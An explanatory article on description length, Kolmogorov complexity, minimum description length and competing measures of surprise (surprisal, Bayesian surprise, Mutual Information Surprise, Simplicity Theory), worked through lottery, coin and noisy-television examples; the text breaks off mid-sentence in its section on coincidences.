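# Description length as a measure of surprise and relevance for agents

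## Description length, probability and world models

Description length is the number of bits (binary digits) needed to specify something in an agreed language. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, the branch of computer science that measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that produce it. Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers also use it to predict what an observer will find surprising and to identify which features of a situation matter. The observer may be a person or a program, and is called an agent if it also acts on what it sees.

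Improbability alone is a poor measure of surprise, as lotteries show. On 1 December 2020 the South African Powerball produced the numbers 8, 5, 9, 7 and 6, and the bonus number 10. Buchsbaum (2020), in *South African lottery draws consecutive 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10*, reported that people immediately alleged fraud and that the regulator promised a review. Lottery Daily's *ITHUBA and Szrek2Solutions confirm validity of surprising South Africa national lottery result* (2020) reported that the operator and the supplier of its random number generator later confirmed the draw was valid. Drawing five numbers from 50 and one from 20 gives 42,375,200 possible outcomes, all equally likely in a fair draw. The numbers 3, 17, 22, 38, 41 and 12 would have been just as improbable, but would hardly have made the news. The usual textbook version of the puzzle uses 1-2-3-4-5-6, which is also exactly as likely as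 any other outcome.

One reply is that such things have to happen sometimes. In the Tinbergen Institute's *The Whims of a Lottery*, the probability theorist Henk Tijms imagined 200 lotteries around the world, each drawing six numbers from 42 twice a week. The chance that at least one of them produces six consecutive numbers is 13.6% within a year and 52% within five years. This is a good answer to the charge of fraud, but it doesn't explain the surprise. Tijms had to choose consecutive numbers as the "exceptional" event before calculating anything, and he doesn't explain why everyone picks out that event and not some other.

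White noise poses the opposite problem. Take a screen of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white at random. Any particular frame has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and nobody can predict the next one, yet people stop watching almost at once. *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* (Dessalles, 2011) uses noise to argue that relevance cannot be a mere failure to anticipate. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) compares the noisy screen with a dark room, where the unchanging view is perfectly predictable, and observes that both are boring. A frame of noise also almost always needs a long description, of about as many bits as it has pixels, while the draw that caused the uproar has a very short one. Any theory of surprise that uses probability and description length therefore has to combine them or add something to them, since surprise is not the same as either low probability or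 a long description.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity formalizes the idea of a shortest description. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently in the 1960s (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*). The definition uses a fixed universal machine, which can run any program that any computer can run. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a bit string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this machine print x and halt. No procedure computes K(x) for every x, so practical work relies on approximations.

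*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it is almost certainly a print command followed by the whole sequence. The third has about four 0s for every 1 and no other pattern, so it can be compressed, but only to a fixed fraction of its length. Regularity can also be hard to see. The binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but a program of fixed size can generate the first n of them when given n, and specifying n takes only about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits.

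The length of the shortest program for x depends on the choice of machine, but the invariance theorem states that the lengths for any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

Observers usually know something already, and conditional complexity takes this into account. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine receives y as input. If y is x itself, the program only has to copy its input, so K(x|x) is a few bits. If y has nothing to do with x, K(x|y) is about as large as K(x). A translation of a novel falls between these extremes, because the original supplies most of the plot but not the translator's choices. Kolmogorov wanted a measure that could apply to such cases. Describing x and y together takes K(x) bits plus the bits needed to describe y given the shortest program for x, up to a constant.

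Most strings resemble the coin tosses, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. A description is itself a string of bits, and each one picks out at most one object. For example, there are 1,024 strings of 10 bits but only 127 possible descriptions of six bits or fewer, counting the empty one. At most 127 of the strings, fewer than one in eight, can therefore shrink by more than three bits. For strings of any length, the fraction that can shrink by more than k bits is below 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million when k is 20. This limit applies to every description language, because they all have the same number of short bit strings available.

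Grünwald points out, however, that after seeing the data, anyone can invent a language in which that particular string has the one-bit description "1". The counting argument applies only to a language that was in place before the data arrived. With enough freedom to choose the language after the draw, a lottery player could call any result simple. The draw 5-6-7-8-9-10 is different because its short description relies on counting, which people could already do before the draw.

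### Code length and probability

Counting descriptions treats all strings alike. When some outcomes are more likely than others, a good code gives the likely ones shorter words. Suppose a weather station sends one of four reports each day:

| Report | Probability | Code word | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cloud | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| Rain | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| Snow | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

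Each length equals −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the report. Halving the probability adds one bit to the word. The station sends 1.75 bits a day on average, against 2 bits for a code with four words of equal length. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no unambiguous code can have an average length below the entropy of the source, which is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all outcomes. The entropy here is also 1.75 bits, so no other such code can have a shorter average.

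The four words form a prefix code, meaning that no word is the beginning of another, so a receiver can read a run of reports without separators. The string 0111100 splits only into 0, 111, 10 and 0, or sun, snow, cloud, sun. The prefix condition limits how many short words a code can have. According to the Kraft inequality, a prefix code with word lengths l₁, l₂, … exists exactly when the sum of 2⁻ˡ over its words is at most 1. In the weather code the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, the maximum, so shortening the word for snow would mean lengthening some other word.

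Probabilities obey the same limit, since they too add up to 1, so prefix codes and probabilities can be converted into each other. Any probability distribution yields a prefix code with lengths −log₂ p, rounded up to whole bits. Any prefix code also assigns a probability of 2⁻ˡ to each codeword of length l, whether or not its designer had probabilities in mind. The correspondence is old, but much of the theory still depends on it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) uses it to connect learning with compression, because accurate predictions give short descriptions of likely data.

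For the Powerball, the rule gives every possible draw a code length of log₂ 42,375,200, or about 25.3 bits. Code length under the assumption of a fair lottery therefore only restates the puzzle in bits. Kolmogorov complexity does distinguish the cases. If a coin is fair, ten thousand heads in a row and ten thousand mixed tosses both have a code length of 10,000 bits, but only the run of heads has a short program.

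Kolmogorov complexity and negative log probability nearly agree on average. Grünwald and Vitányi show that when strings are drawn from a computable distribution, their expected Kolmogorov complexity is at least the entropy and exceeds it by at most the complexity of the distribution plus a constant. The two measures can still differ enormously on a single string, which matters because people are surprised by single events.

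### Two-part codes

So far the probabilities have been known in advance, but they seldom are. The minimum description length (MDL) principle deals with this by counting the bits needed to describe the model as well as the data. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978, together with its simplest tool, the two-part code. The first part encodes a hypothesis H in L(H) bits, and the second uses H to encode the data D in L(D|H) bits. The best hypothesis minimizes the sum L(H) + L(D|H).

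Suppose Grünwald's in-between sequence has exactly 2,000 1s among its 10,000 bits. The hypothesis of a fair coin takes almost no bits to state but leaves 10,000 bits of data to encode. The hypothesis of a coin that gives a 1 one time in five takes about 14 bits, enough to state the fraction to the nearest ten-thousandth. Each 1 then takes log₂ 5 bits, or 2.32, and each 0 takes log₂ (5/4), or 0.32, so the data take 7,219 bits and the total is 7,233. A third hypothesis, which memorises the entire sequence, leaves nothing to encode but takes 10,000 bits to state. The biased coin gives the shortest total by more than 2,700 bits, and memorising the sequence saves nothing compared with the fair coin.

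The same sum guards against overfitting in ordinary statistics. A polynomial with enough terms passes through every point on a graph, including the noise, but its coefficients take many bits to write down. A straight line takes fewer bits but may leave large errors to encode. MDL usually selects a model of intermediate complexity. Grünwald argues that preferring simple models can be a useful strategy for learning from limited data even when the truth is complicated.

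The weakness of two-part codes is that the length of the hypothesis, L(H), may be short in one code and long in another. Once a hypothesis assigns probabilities, −log₂ P(D|H) is the only reasonable length for the data, but nothing comparable fixes L(H). Rissanen later avoided this problem with one-part codes, which encode the data against a whole family of hypotheses at once. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, still count two-part codes as important in practice. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) extends them to Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The paper proves that there are two-part codes whose shortest total length is no more than a constant longer than that of any other two-part code, and that this constant does not depend on the data. It is the same kind of constant as in the invariance theorem,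 so the choice of code can still matter a good deal with small samples.

### World models

A hypothesis about a coin is a very small world model, though the term "world model" has no settled definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses it for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) ties it directly to description length by defining a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under limited computing resources. The number of bits needed to describe a situation depends on the observer's beliefs about how situations come about, because those beliefs determine the probabilities, and the probabilities determine the code lengths.

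The length of a description is therefore defined only relative to a model. The sequence with 2,000 1s takes 7,219 bits for an observer who expects one 1 in every five tosses, and 10,000 bits for one who believes the coin is fair. An observer who has the bias backwards, and expects four 1s in every five tosses, needs 19,219 bits, nearly twice as many as writing the sequence out. Short descriptions are still useful in daily life, despite the counting argument, because although few strings are compressible in any one language, an observer whose model fits its surroundings will keep encountering those few.

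An observer's computing power matters as well as its beliefs. An observer who recognises the digits of π can replace 10,000 of them with a short program. Another observer may have a computer that could run the program but not enough time to find it, and for that observer the digits are effectively random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses this idea to define a measure that counts only the structure an observer with bounded computation can extract from data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, likewise treat interest as a relation between an object's structure and the learner's current state.

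Researchers have combined these ideas into four main answers to the puzzles of the lottery and the noisy screen. The first uses only probability, and measures surprise either by how improbable an event was or by how far it changes the observer's beliefs. The second, from Dessalles, compares the number of bits the world needs to produce a situation with the number the observer needs to describe it. The third, from algorithmic statistics, measures how poorly an object fits a model that was supposed to account for it. The fourth, from Schmidhuber, concerns interest more than surprise. It treats data as interesting for as long as the observer keeps getting better at compressing them.

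## Surprise as improbability or change of belief

In the simplest theory, an event surprises an observer to the extent that the observer thought it improbable. The usual measure is surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the observer's world model assigned to the event beforehand. An event that was sure to happen has a surprisal of 0 bits, the result of a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and an event with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits.

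The lottery example counts against this theory, but surprisal has two advantages. It depends on the observer, as surprise does, and it is easy to obtain from any system that makes predictions. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, calculates it directly from the probabilities that language models assign to the next word. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" has a low surprisal and "Tokyo" a high one. Katz also cites psycholinguistic studies in which a word's surprisal correlates with reading times, eye movements and brain responses, though researchers still debate how far this holds.

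Surprisal is already a description length. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before it, so the surprisals of the symbols add up to the surprisal of the sequence. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, uses a predictor's probabilities to encode the sequence in a file at most about two bits longer than this sum, so a better predictor produces a shorter file. A receiver with the same predictor can decode the file.

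Take again the 10,000 tosses with 2,000 1s. Before each toss, an observer who knows nothing about the coin can estimate the chance of a 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses so far plus two. This gives 1/2 for the first toss. The surprisals add up to 7,226 bits, whatever the order of the tosses. That is about 7 bits more than for an observer who knew the bias from the start. The two-part code used 7,233 bits, including 14 to state the bias, which the learning observer never states.

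Surprisal does measure description length, but only in the code that fits the observer's model. For a fair lottery, that code gives every draw the same length.

### The noisy television

Surprisal causes a more practical problem when it serves as a goal. Designers of learning agents sometimes reward an agent for prediction error, in the hope that it will look for things it can't yet predict, learn them and move on. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe how this fails as the "Noisy TV" problem. Suppose such an agent is in a building where one room has a television showing static, on the 100-by-100 screen described earlier. Once the agent has learned the corridors, a view of one might take a few dozen bits to encode. A frame of static takes 10,000 bits no matter how long the agent has watched, so the agent gets the most reward by watching static forever.

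Other ways of scoring the error don't help. The best guess for a pixel that is randomly 0 or 1 is 1/2, which gives a squared error of 1/4 per pixel and 2,500 per frame, however long the agent watches. Rewarding the agent for rare sights also fails, because the same frame of static almost never appears twice.

The agent needs to separate uncertainty that learning can reduce from uncertainty that it can't. One attempt, Residual Information Surprise, subtracts the surprisal of the most probable outcome from the surprisal of the actual one. All frames of fair static are equally probable, so the difference is zero and the agent has no reason to keep watching the television. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, object that finding the most probable outcome requires an oracle that knows the true probabilities. A worse problem is that the measure still rewards noise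 when outcomes are not equally probable. If each pixel is white 80% of the time, the most probable frame is entirely white, and a typical frame with 2,000 black pixels exceeds its surprisal by 4,000 bits. The agent would therefore keep watching this static, even though every draw of a fair lottery scores zero.

### Bayesian surprise

A more thorough answer is to measure how much an observation changes the observer's mind. In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2005), Itti and Baldi start with an observer who holds several hypotheses about the world, each with a probability. New data D change the probability of each hypothesis M from P(M) to P(M|D) by Bayes' theorem. Bayesian surprise is the relative entropy between the beliefs after and before:

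S(D) = Σ P(M|D) log₂ [P(M|D) / P(M)],

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. It is zero when the data leave the beliefs as they were. Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow", which for a single hypothesis corresponds to a doubling of its probability.

Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the observer gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. The coin lands heads twice and then tails:

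| Toss | Probability that the coin is fair, after the toss | Surprisal (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/3 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Heads | 1/5 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Tails | 1 | 3.32 | 2.32 |
| Any later toss | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The tail rules out the two-headed coin and produces a large Bayesian surprise. The observer now knows that the tosses are noise. Each later toss still has a surprisal of 1 bit, because nobody can predict it, but its Bayesian surprise is zero. An agent rewarded for Bayesian surprise would lose interest in this coin after the third toss, and in the television once it had concluded that the pixels were random.

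*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* (2025) splits surprisal exactly into Bayesian surprise and the uncertainty about the observation that remains under the updated beliefs. For the tail in the table, the 3.32 bits of surprisal divide into 2.32 bits of Bayesian surprise and 1 bit of remaining uncertainty about the toss. The paper treats habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus, as a fall in Bayesian surprise.

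This only works if the observer's hypotheses include the right kind of noise. An observer who believed a hidden rule determined every pixel, and who had endless candidate rules, would keep discarding rules and keep being surprised.

Itti and Baldi also contrast surprise with the detection of outliers. An observation can be extremely improbable under every hypothesis and still provide no evidence about which is true. If the coin has a one-in-a-million chance of landing on its edge, whether it is fair or two-headed, that outcome has a surprisal of about 20 bits and a Bayesian surprise of zero. Itti and Baldi count this as an advantage, since attention to such an event would be wasted. But most people would be astonished by a coin standing on its edge. A defender of Bayesian surprise can reply that people have more than two hypotheses and start to wonder about the table or a hidden magnet. That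 is plausible, but much of the explanation then depends on hypotheses that nobody has specified.

Itti and Baldi tested whether the theory predicts where people look. Four of eight observers watched each of 50 clips of outdoor scenes, video games and television, which lasted just over 25 minutes in total. An eye tracker recorded 10,192 saccades, the quick jumps of the eye. For each frame, a program computed surprise from simple models of small image patches, using 72 detectors for features such as colour, orientation and motion. Itti and Baldi then compared surprise at the places where people looked with surprise at random places. They did the same for five rival measures: local contrast, edges, entropy, motion, and a measure of saliency based on outliers.

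Of the computed measures, surprise predicted gaze best. Its score was nearly 20% higher than that of saliency, the second-best measure, and 60% higher than that of entropy, the best measure that ignored change over time. About 72% of saccades went to places with above-average surprise. This rose to 76% for targets that two viewers chose at the same time, 80% for three and 84% for all four. A map made from the other three viewers' gaze did better than any of the computed measures.

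Blinking lights and coloured static keep triggering an outlier detector but soon stop counting as surprising on this measure, which probably explains part of the measure's lead. The result supports Bayesian surprise as a model of early visual attention. It is much weaker evidence about surprise in the ordinary sense, because the program had no access to viewers' beliefs about the news or the game, and looking at something doesn't show that the viewer was surprised by it.

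### Ordering the variants

Surprisal and Bayesian surprise have many relatives. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, put 18 definitions into one mathematical framework. Their observer has beliefs about a hidden parameter of the environment, such as the bias of a coin, and allows for a fixed chance at each step that the parameter has suddenly changed. They sort the definitions by what each one measures:

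| Category | Quantity measured | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | How unlikely the observation was, or how far from the forecast | Surprisal, state prediction error, absolute and squared error, reward prediction error, minimized free energy |
| Change-point detection | How strongly the observation suggests that the environment has changed | Bayes Factor surprise, difference in surprisal |
| Confidence correction | Mismatch, with extra weight for a confident observer | Confidence Corrected surprise |
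| Information gain | How much the observer's beliefs or forecasts moved | Bayesian surprise, postdictive surprise |

Some of these measures always rank events in the same order. State prediction error, 1 − p, rises and falls with surprisal, −log p, so an experiment that looks only at the ordering of events can't distinguish the two. Other pairs give different rankings only under certain conditions. Bayes Factor surprise divides the probability of an observation under the observer's original prior by its probability under current beliefs. If the prior makes all observations equally probable, this ratio also rises and falls with surprisal. Nearly all the published tasks that Modirshanechi and colleagues examined have such a flat prior, so those tasks can't show which of the two measures the brain uses.

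When the prior isn't flat, the two measures can move in opposite directions. An observation that fits the prior well has a lower surprisal, because the observer knows that a change might have caused it, but a higher Bayes Factor surprise, because it suggests that a change has happened. The Bayes Factor surprise is useful for learning. If the environment changes one time in ten, and an observation is nine times as probable under the prior as under current beliefs, the best update gives equal weight to revising those beliefs and to starting again from the prior.

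Relative entropy is not symmetric, so the direction in which it is computed also matters. Modirshanechi and colleagues define Bayesian surprise as the relative entropy of the old beliefs with respect to the new ones, while Itti and Baldi use the reverse direction. In the coin example, the Modirshanechi version is infinite for the tail, because the new beliefs give zero probability to a hypothesis the observer had thought 80% likely.

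Modirshanechi and colleagues speculate that the brain computes at least one measure from each category, for different purposes. If so, there is little point in looking for a single correct formula.

### Mutual Information Surprise

Wang and colleagues think the existing measures have deeper faults, at least for machines that run their own experiments. Surprisal can be high even when an observation teaches nothing. Each spot on a uniform dartboard is improbable, so a dart has high surprisal wherever it lands. Bayesian surprise has the opposite fault of growing "stubborn", because each new observation moves beliefs less as data accumulate. Their example is the J particle, whose lifetime was unusually long for its class. They argue that a single such observation would hardly shift beliefs formed from all the earlier particles. Confidence Corrected and Bayes Factor surprise avoid this by comparing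 current beliefs with those of a naive observer, but someone has to choose the naive prior. All of these measures also assess one observation at a time, and flag surprise only when it is high, never when it is suspiciously low.

The charge of stubbornness is only partly right. In the coin example, a tail after ten heads has a Bayesian surprise of 10 bits, far more than the 2.32 bits after two heads. More data made the observer easier to surprise because the tail could confirm a rival hypothesis. Bayesian surprise fades when the observer is only refining an estimate within one kind of model. An observer who had assigned some probability to an unknown kind of particle would have reacted strongly to the J.

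Wang and colleagues' own measure looks at a batch of observations. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing a system's input saves in describing its output. If the output is the last digit of a random whole number, the input determines it completely and saves 3.32 bits. If the output is a random digit, the input saves nothing. Mutual Information Surprise (MIS) is the change in the estimated mutual information when m new observations join n old ones:

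MIS = Î(n + m) − Î(n).

A large increase counts as "enlightenment" and a decrease as "frustration". The system reacts when MIS falls outside a band around the change expected from the larger sample alone. The half-width of the band is √(2m ln(2/ρ)) · ln(m + n)/(m + n), where ρ is the accepted rate of false alarms. With 100 old observations, 20 new ones and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the half-width is about 0.63 bits.

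The first test used the last-digit function and started with 100 observations of inputs from 0 to 30. MIS stayed inside the band when the system explored inputs up to 100 in the ordinary way. It fell below the band when the system observed the same point a hundred times, and when random digits replaced the outputs. It rose above the band when the system sampled only points far from those it had seen, when a noisy function became exact, and when new inputs produced new kinds of output. Surprisal and Bayesian surprise mostly fluctuated or drifted in one direction, but they were at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues computed them with a Gaussian process, which suits smooth curves, while the last digit drops from 9 to 0 at every tenth step.

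In the second test, ten simulated sensors mapped pollution on a 50-by-50 grid while the pollution spread and new sources appeared. Wang and colleagues ran four sampling strategies with and without a policy based on MIS. The policy either changed how much the system explored or split its data into old and new parts and later dropped one. It cut the average error by between 24% and 76%. The error fell from 6.64 to 1.60 for a strategy guided by surprisal, and from 2.79 to 0.87 for one guided by Bayesian surprise. The strategies without the policy still did worse, even with 25 samples per step instead of 10.

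These gains are large, but they reflect the whole policy, not only the trigger for discarding data. Discarding stale data should help in a changing environment whatever triggers it, and the only rival that discarded data reset constantly, because it did so whenever its accumulated surprisal passed a low threshold. The theory also has a weakness, because its main theorem assumes so many possible values that hardly any occurs twice. The estimated mutual information is then the logarithm of the sample size, even for unrelated inputs and outputs.

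MIS handles the noisy television, since static would register as frustration rather than reward. But it needs at least two new observations to register a change. It indicates whether a machine is still learning, which makes it close to Schmidhuber's compression progress, and it doesn't explain why one lottery draw caused an uproar.

### Regular causes and chance

The best probabilistic answer to the lottery puzzle comes from psychology. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, argue that people who call a sequence random are not estimating how likely chance was to produce it. They are judging whether chance produced it or something else did. The evidence that an observation x gives for a regular cause is a log likelihood ratio:

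coincidence(x) = log₂ [P(x|regular) / P(x|random)].

Randomness is the same quantity with the sign reversed. A fair coin lands heads eight times in a row with a probability of 1/256. If the regular alternative is a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value, the probability is 1/9, so eight heads favour a regular cause by a factor of about 28. Any particular sequence of four heads and four tails also has a probability of 1/256 under chance, but only 1/630 under the alternative, so it favours chance by a factor of about 2.5. This version ignores order, so a perfect alternation of heads and tails would look as random as any other even mixture. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest correcting this by adding alternation to the regular causes.

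A common explanation of the puzzle, that people compare kinds of outcome and "all heads" is a rarer kind than "some of each", is incomplete. *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, by Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues, gives a counterexample. Fifteen heads and eight tails in 23 tosses (5.8%) is a less probable kind of result than four heads in four tosses (6.3%), but a jumbled sequence of the first kind looks more random.

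The likelihood ratio does separate the Powerball draws. Suppose an observer considers 1,000 possible patterns equally likely if the draw has a regular cause. One is a consecutive run of the five main numbers and the bonus number, which fits 15 draws, from 1-2-3-4-5 with 6 up to 15-16-17-18-19 with 20. Another is no pattern at all, which Griffiths and Tenenbaum include so that every outcome has some probability. The draw 5-6-7-8-9-10 then has a probability of about 1 in 15,000 under a regular cause and 1 in 42,375,200 under chance, which amounts to 11.5 bits of evidence for a regular cause. The draw 3, 17, 22, 38, 41 and 12 fits only the hypothesis of no pattern, so it gives 10 bits of evidence for chance. The two draws are equally improbable in a fair lottery, but the evidence they provide differs by more than 21 bits, and calculating it doesn't require a measure of complexity.

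It also explains how a person can find the draw striking and still believe it was fair, because the strength of a coincidence depends on the evidence alone, whatever the observer concludes. If the observer began with odds of a million to one against a rigged lottery, the odds afterwards are still about 350 to 1 against. Bayesian surprise over the two explanations, rigged or fair, is only 0.03 bits, because the observer's beliefs have barely changed. For the lottery, measuring the strength of the evidence seems closer to the truth than measuring the change in belief.

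The strength of the evidence now depends on the list of regular causes. The 1,000 patterns above were invented for the example, and with a million equally likely patterns the evidence from the consecutive draw would shrink to 1.5 bits. Like a description language, the list must also be fixed before the draw. Griffiths and Tenenbaum wrote their lists by hand. Their list for birthdays contained dates close together, dates in the same month and dates with the same day number. They gave every item equal weight for simplicity, though they acknowledged that real observers may not. With these lists the model matched people's ratings well, but a list drawn up with human habits in mind already contains much of what a theory of surprise should explain.

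A more principled source is the set of all computer programs. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2003), in *Probability, algorithmic complexity, and subjective randomness*, brought algorithmic complexity into the account, and the later paper with Daniels works out the connection. Feed a universal machine random bits as its program. Any particular program of length l comes up with a probability of 2⁻ˡ, so the probability that the machine prints x is the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all programs that print x. Ray Solomonoff proposed this distribution in 1964. Short programs dominate the sum, and its negative logarithm equals K(x) up to a constant. If this distribution stands in for P(x|regular), and x is a sequence of n coin tosses, the evidence for a regular cause becomes

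n − K(x),

again up to a constant. This is the number of bits by which a program can shorten the sequence. The likelihood ratio can do without a separate notion of complexity only while someone supplies the list of causes. Once the list has to cover every computable regularity, Kolmogorov complexity comes back as the prior, and the formula is a difference between two description lengths, much like Dessalles's measure of unexpectedness.

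The problem with the universal list is that it contains far more patterns than people can see. For example, the binary digits of π count as highly regular on this measure. Griffiths and colleagues therefore use simpler machines than a universal one, or a smaller set of distributions. Either change brings the measure closer to human judgment, but researchers then have to choose the machine or distributions based on what psychologists already know about the patterns people notice.

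## Surprise as a gap between producing and describing

Jean-Louis Dessalles, a cognitive scientist at Télécom Paris, builds surprise out of two description lengths. On his account a situation is surprising when it is simpler to describe than to produce. A frame of static is hard to produce and just as hard to describe, and a dark room is easy on both counts, so neither holds anyone's attention. Six consecutive lottery numbers are as hard to produce as any others but much easier to describe. Dessalles calls the account Simplicity Theory, and its central quantity is unexpectedness:

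U(s) = Cw(s) − C(s).

Generation complexity, Cw(s), is the length in bits of the shortest set of instructions that makes the world, as the observer models it, produce the situation s. Description complexity, C(s), is the length of the shortest description of s available to that observer.

### The two machines

Kolmogorov complexity refers to a single universal machine. Dessalles replaces it with two more limited machines, and both of them belong to the observer.

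The world machine follows the observer's beliefs about how things happen, even if they are false. It starts from the present state of the world, so anything the observer already takes to exist requires no bits to generate, as Dessalles (2008) explains on the theory's website. The instructions only have to specify what is not yet determined. Suppose a visitor reaches someone's house by chance after crossing five junctions, each with three ways onward. Producing the visit takes 5 × log₂ 3, or about 7.9 bits. If several causal stories could lead to the same situation, Cw is the length of the shortest. Because the machine has no memory, generating the same lottery number twice takes twice as many bits as generating it once.

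The description machine may use everything the observer knows and can compute, including memories, arithmetic, copying and comparison. It can describe a repeated number once and add "again". It can also identify items by their rank in a list. Dessalles ranked American presidents by web hits in 2011, which gave Barack Obama a code length of 0 bits, George W. Bush and John Kennedy 1 bit each, and Bill Clinton 2. These code words have no end markers, so they don't satisfy the Kraft inequality. Dessalles accepts this because it allows shorter codes.

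Two observers can need descriptions of quite different lengths for the same object. Most people need all five digits to describe 28561, but a few will recognise the fourth power of 13 (Dessalles, 2011, *A Structural Model of Intuitive Probability*). *Description complexity and the O-Machine* (Dessalles, 2008) uses C(s) for the best compression that a particular observer has found within a given time. Unlike K(x), C(s) is computable, given a computable model of the observer.

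A description has to identify one particular situation, not just its kind. "A window" is a short phrase, but it doesn't distinguish this window from all the others, so an ordinary window is complex in this sense. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026), AI agents that used unexpectedness as their criterion for drawing on a shared canvas often confused low description complexity with a plain appearance. The objection that complicated things can be surprising rests on the same confusion, since a thing that looks complicated can have a short description. Among eleven shapes of which ten are squares, picking out a particular square takes about 3.5 bits, while the irregular shape can be described as "the odd one", however intricate its outline.

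### Lotteries, leaves and strangers

There are 13,983,816 ways to draw six numbers from 49 when order doesn't matter, so producing any particular draw takes 23.7 bits. Describing an ordinary draw also takes about 23.7 bits, because the observer can do no better than pick it out from all the possible draws. Its unexpectedness, the gap between the two, is therefore zero. A consecutive run can be described by its first number and the idea "consecutive". The first number can be anything from 1 to 44, so specifying it takes 5.5 bits. The idea takes another 3 bits if it is one of eight equally available patterns.

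| Situation | Cw (bits) | C (bits) | U (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draw of 6 from 49 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 0 |
| Consecutive run | 23.7 | 8.5 | about 15 |
| Ordinary leaf among 32 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The only white leaf among 32 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Death of a distant stranger | 11 | 33 | −22 |
| Frame of static, 100 by 100 pixels | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

Dessalles puts the generation complexity of such a draw at 6 × log₂ 49, or 33.7 bits. That figure counts the order of the balls and treats each as a fresh choice from all 49. This is fine if the description also gives the order, but otherwise every draw would seem unexpected by 10 bits. Generation complexity and description complexity must therefore refer to the same situation at the same level of detail.

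Dessalles wrote a small program to describe lottery combinations. It had a short-term memory of four items and could recognise steps of one and two. It gave 1-2-3-4-5-6 a complexity of 3 bits, 34-35-36-37-38-39 a complexity of 6 bits, and 14-24-36-38-42-44 a complexity of 26 bits. The run from 1 is simpler than the run from 34 because small numbers take fewer bits to specify.

For the Powerball draw of 5-6-7-8-9-10, producing the result takes 25.3 bits and choosing one of the 15 possible runs takes 3.9. If the idea "consecutive" takes 10 bits to specify, as one of about 1,000 equally likely patterns would, U is 11.5 bits. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's formula gave exactly the same value for the evidence for a regular cause, using the same list of patterns, although the two theories explain the calculation very differently.

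In the leaf example, a ball falls through a branching tree and turns left or right five times, so it can land on any of 32 leaves. Describing an ordinary leaf means listing the five turns or giving an equally long description. If one leaf is white and colour is the only visible difference between leaves, "the white one" has a description length of zero. If the leaves differed in more features, the observer would need extra bits to specify colour. When all outcomes are equally likely, as they are here, unexpectedness is a form of what algorithmic statistics calls randomness deficiency.

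The stranger is a 40-year-old woman who died last week in a place the observer has hardly heard of. She already exists in the world, so producing the event only requires specifying the week of her death among the 2,080 weeks in 40 years, which takes 11 bits. Identifying her among seven billion people takes 33 bits, so U, the difference, is −22. If seven billion people each die in a random one of 2,080 weeks, about 3.4 million die in any given week. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 22, so the negative score reflects how many similar deaths there are, far too many for hers to stand out. If she had been one of the observer's 30 closest friends, the description would take 5 bits and U would be 6.

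The static has zero surprise only because the observer believes that the pixels are random. If the same source produced a white frame, Cw would still be 10,000 bits, but C would be only a few bits, so U would be enormous. For a screen that is always white, both complexities are near zero. *Simplicity Theory and Probability* (Dessalles, 2008) makes the same contrast with trees. A wild wood is complex to describe and to produce. A plantation in straight rows is simple to describe, and it is simple to produce because somebody planned it. The same rows on an island uninhabited for centuries would be astonishing, because they would be just as simple to describe but complex to produce.

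Dessalles also imagines throwing six coins on the floor and finding them in an evenly spaced line. Producing their positions takes 12 numbers, and describing them takes four: two for the first coin, one for the direction of the line and one for the spacing. At 6 bits per number, U is 48 bits. This is a little too high because it leaves out the bits needed to specify the ideas "line" and "evenly spaced", but the arrangement would still be surprising with any reasonable number of bits for them.

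### Coincidences

A coincidence involves two situations, s₁ and s₂. If they have independent causes, the world has to produce each one separately:

Cw(s₁ and s₂) = Cw(s₁) + Cw(s₂).

The observer can describe s₁ first and then use it to describe s₂. This takes C(s₁) + C(s₂|s₁) bits, though some cleverer joint description may take fewer. Subtracting gives a lower bound:

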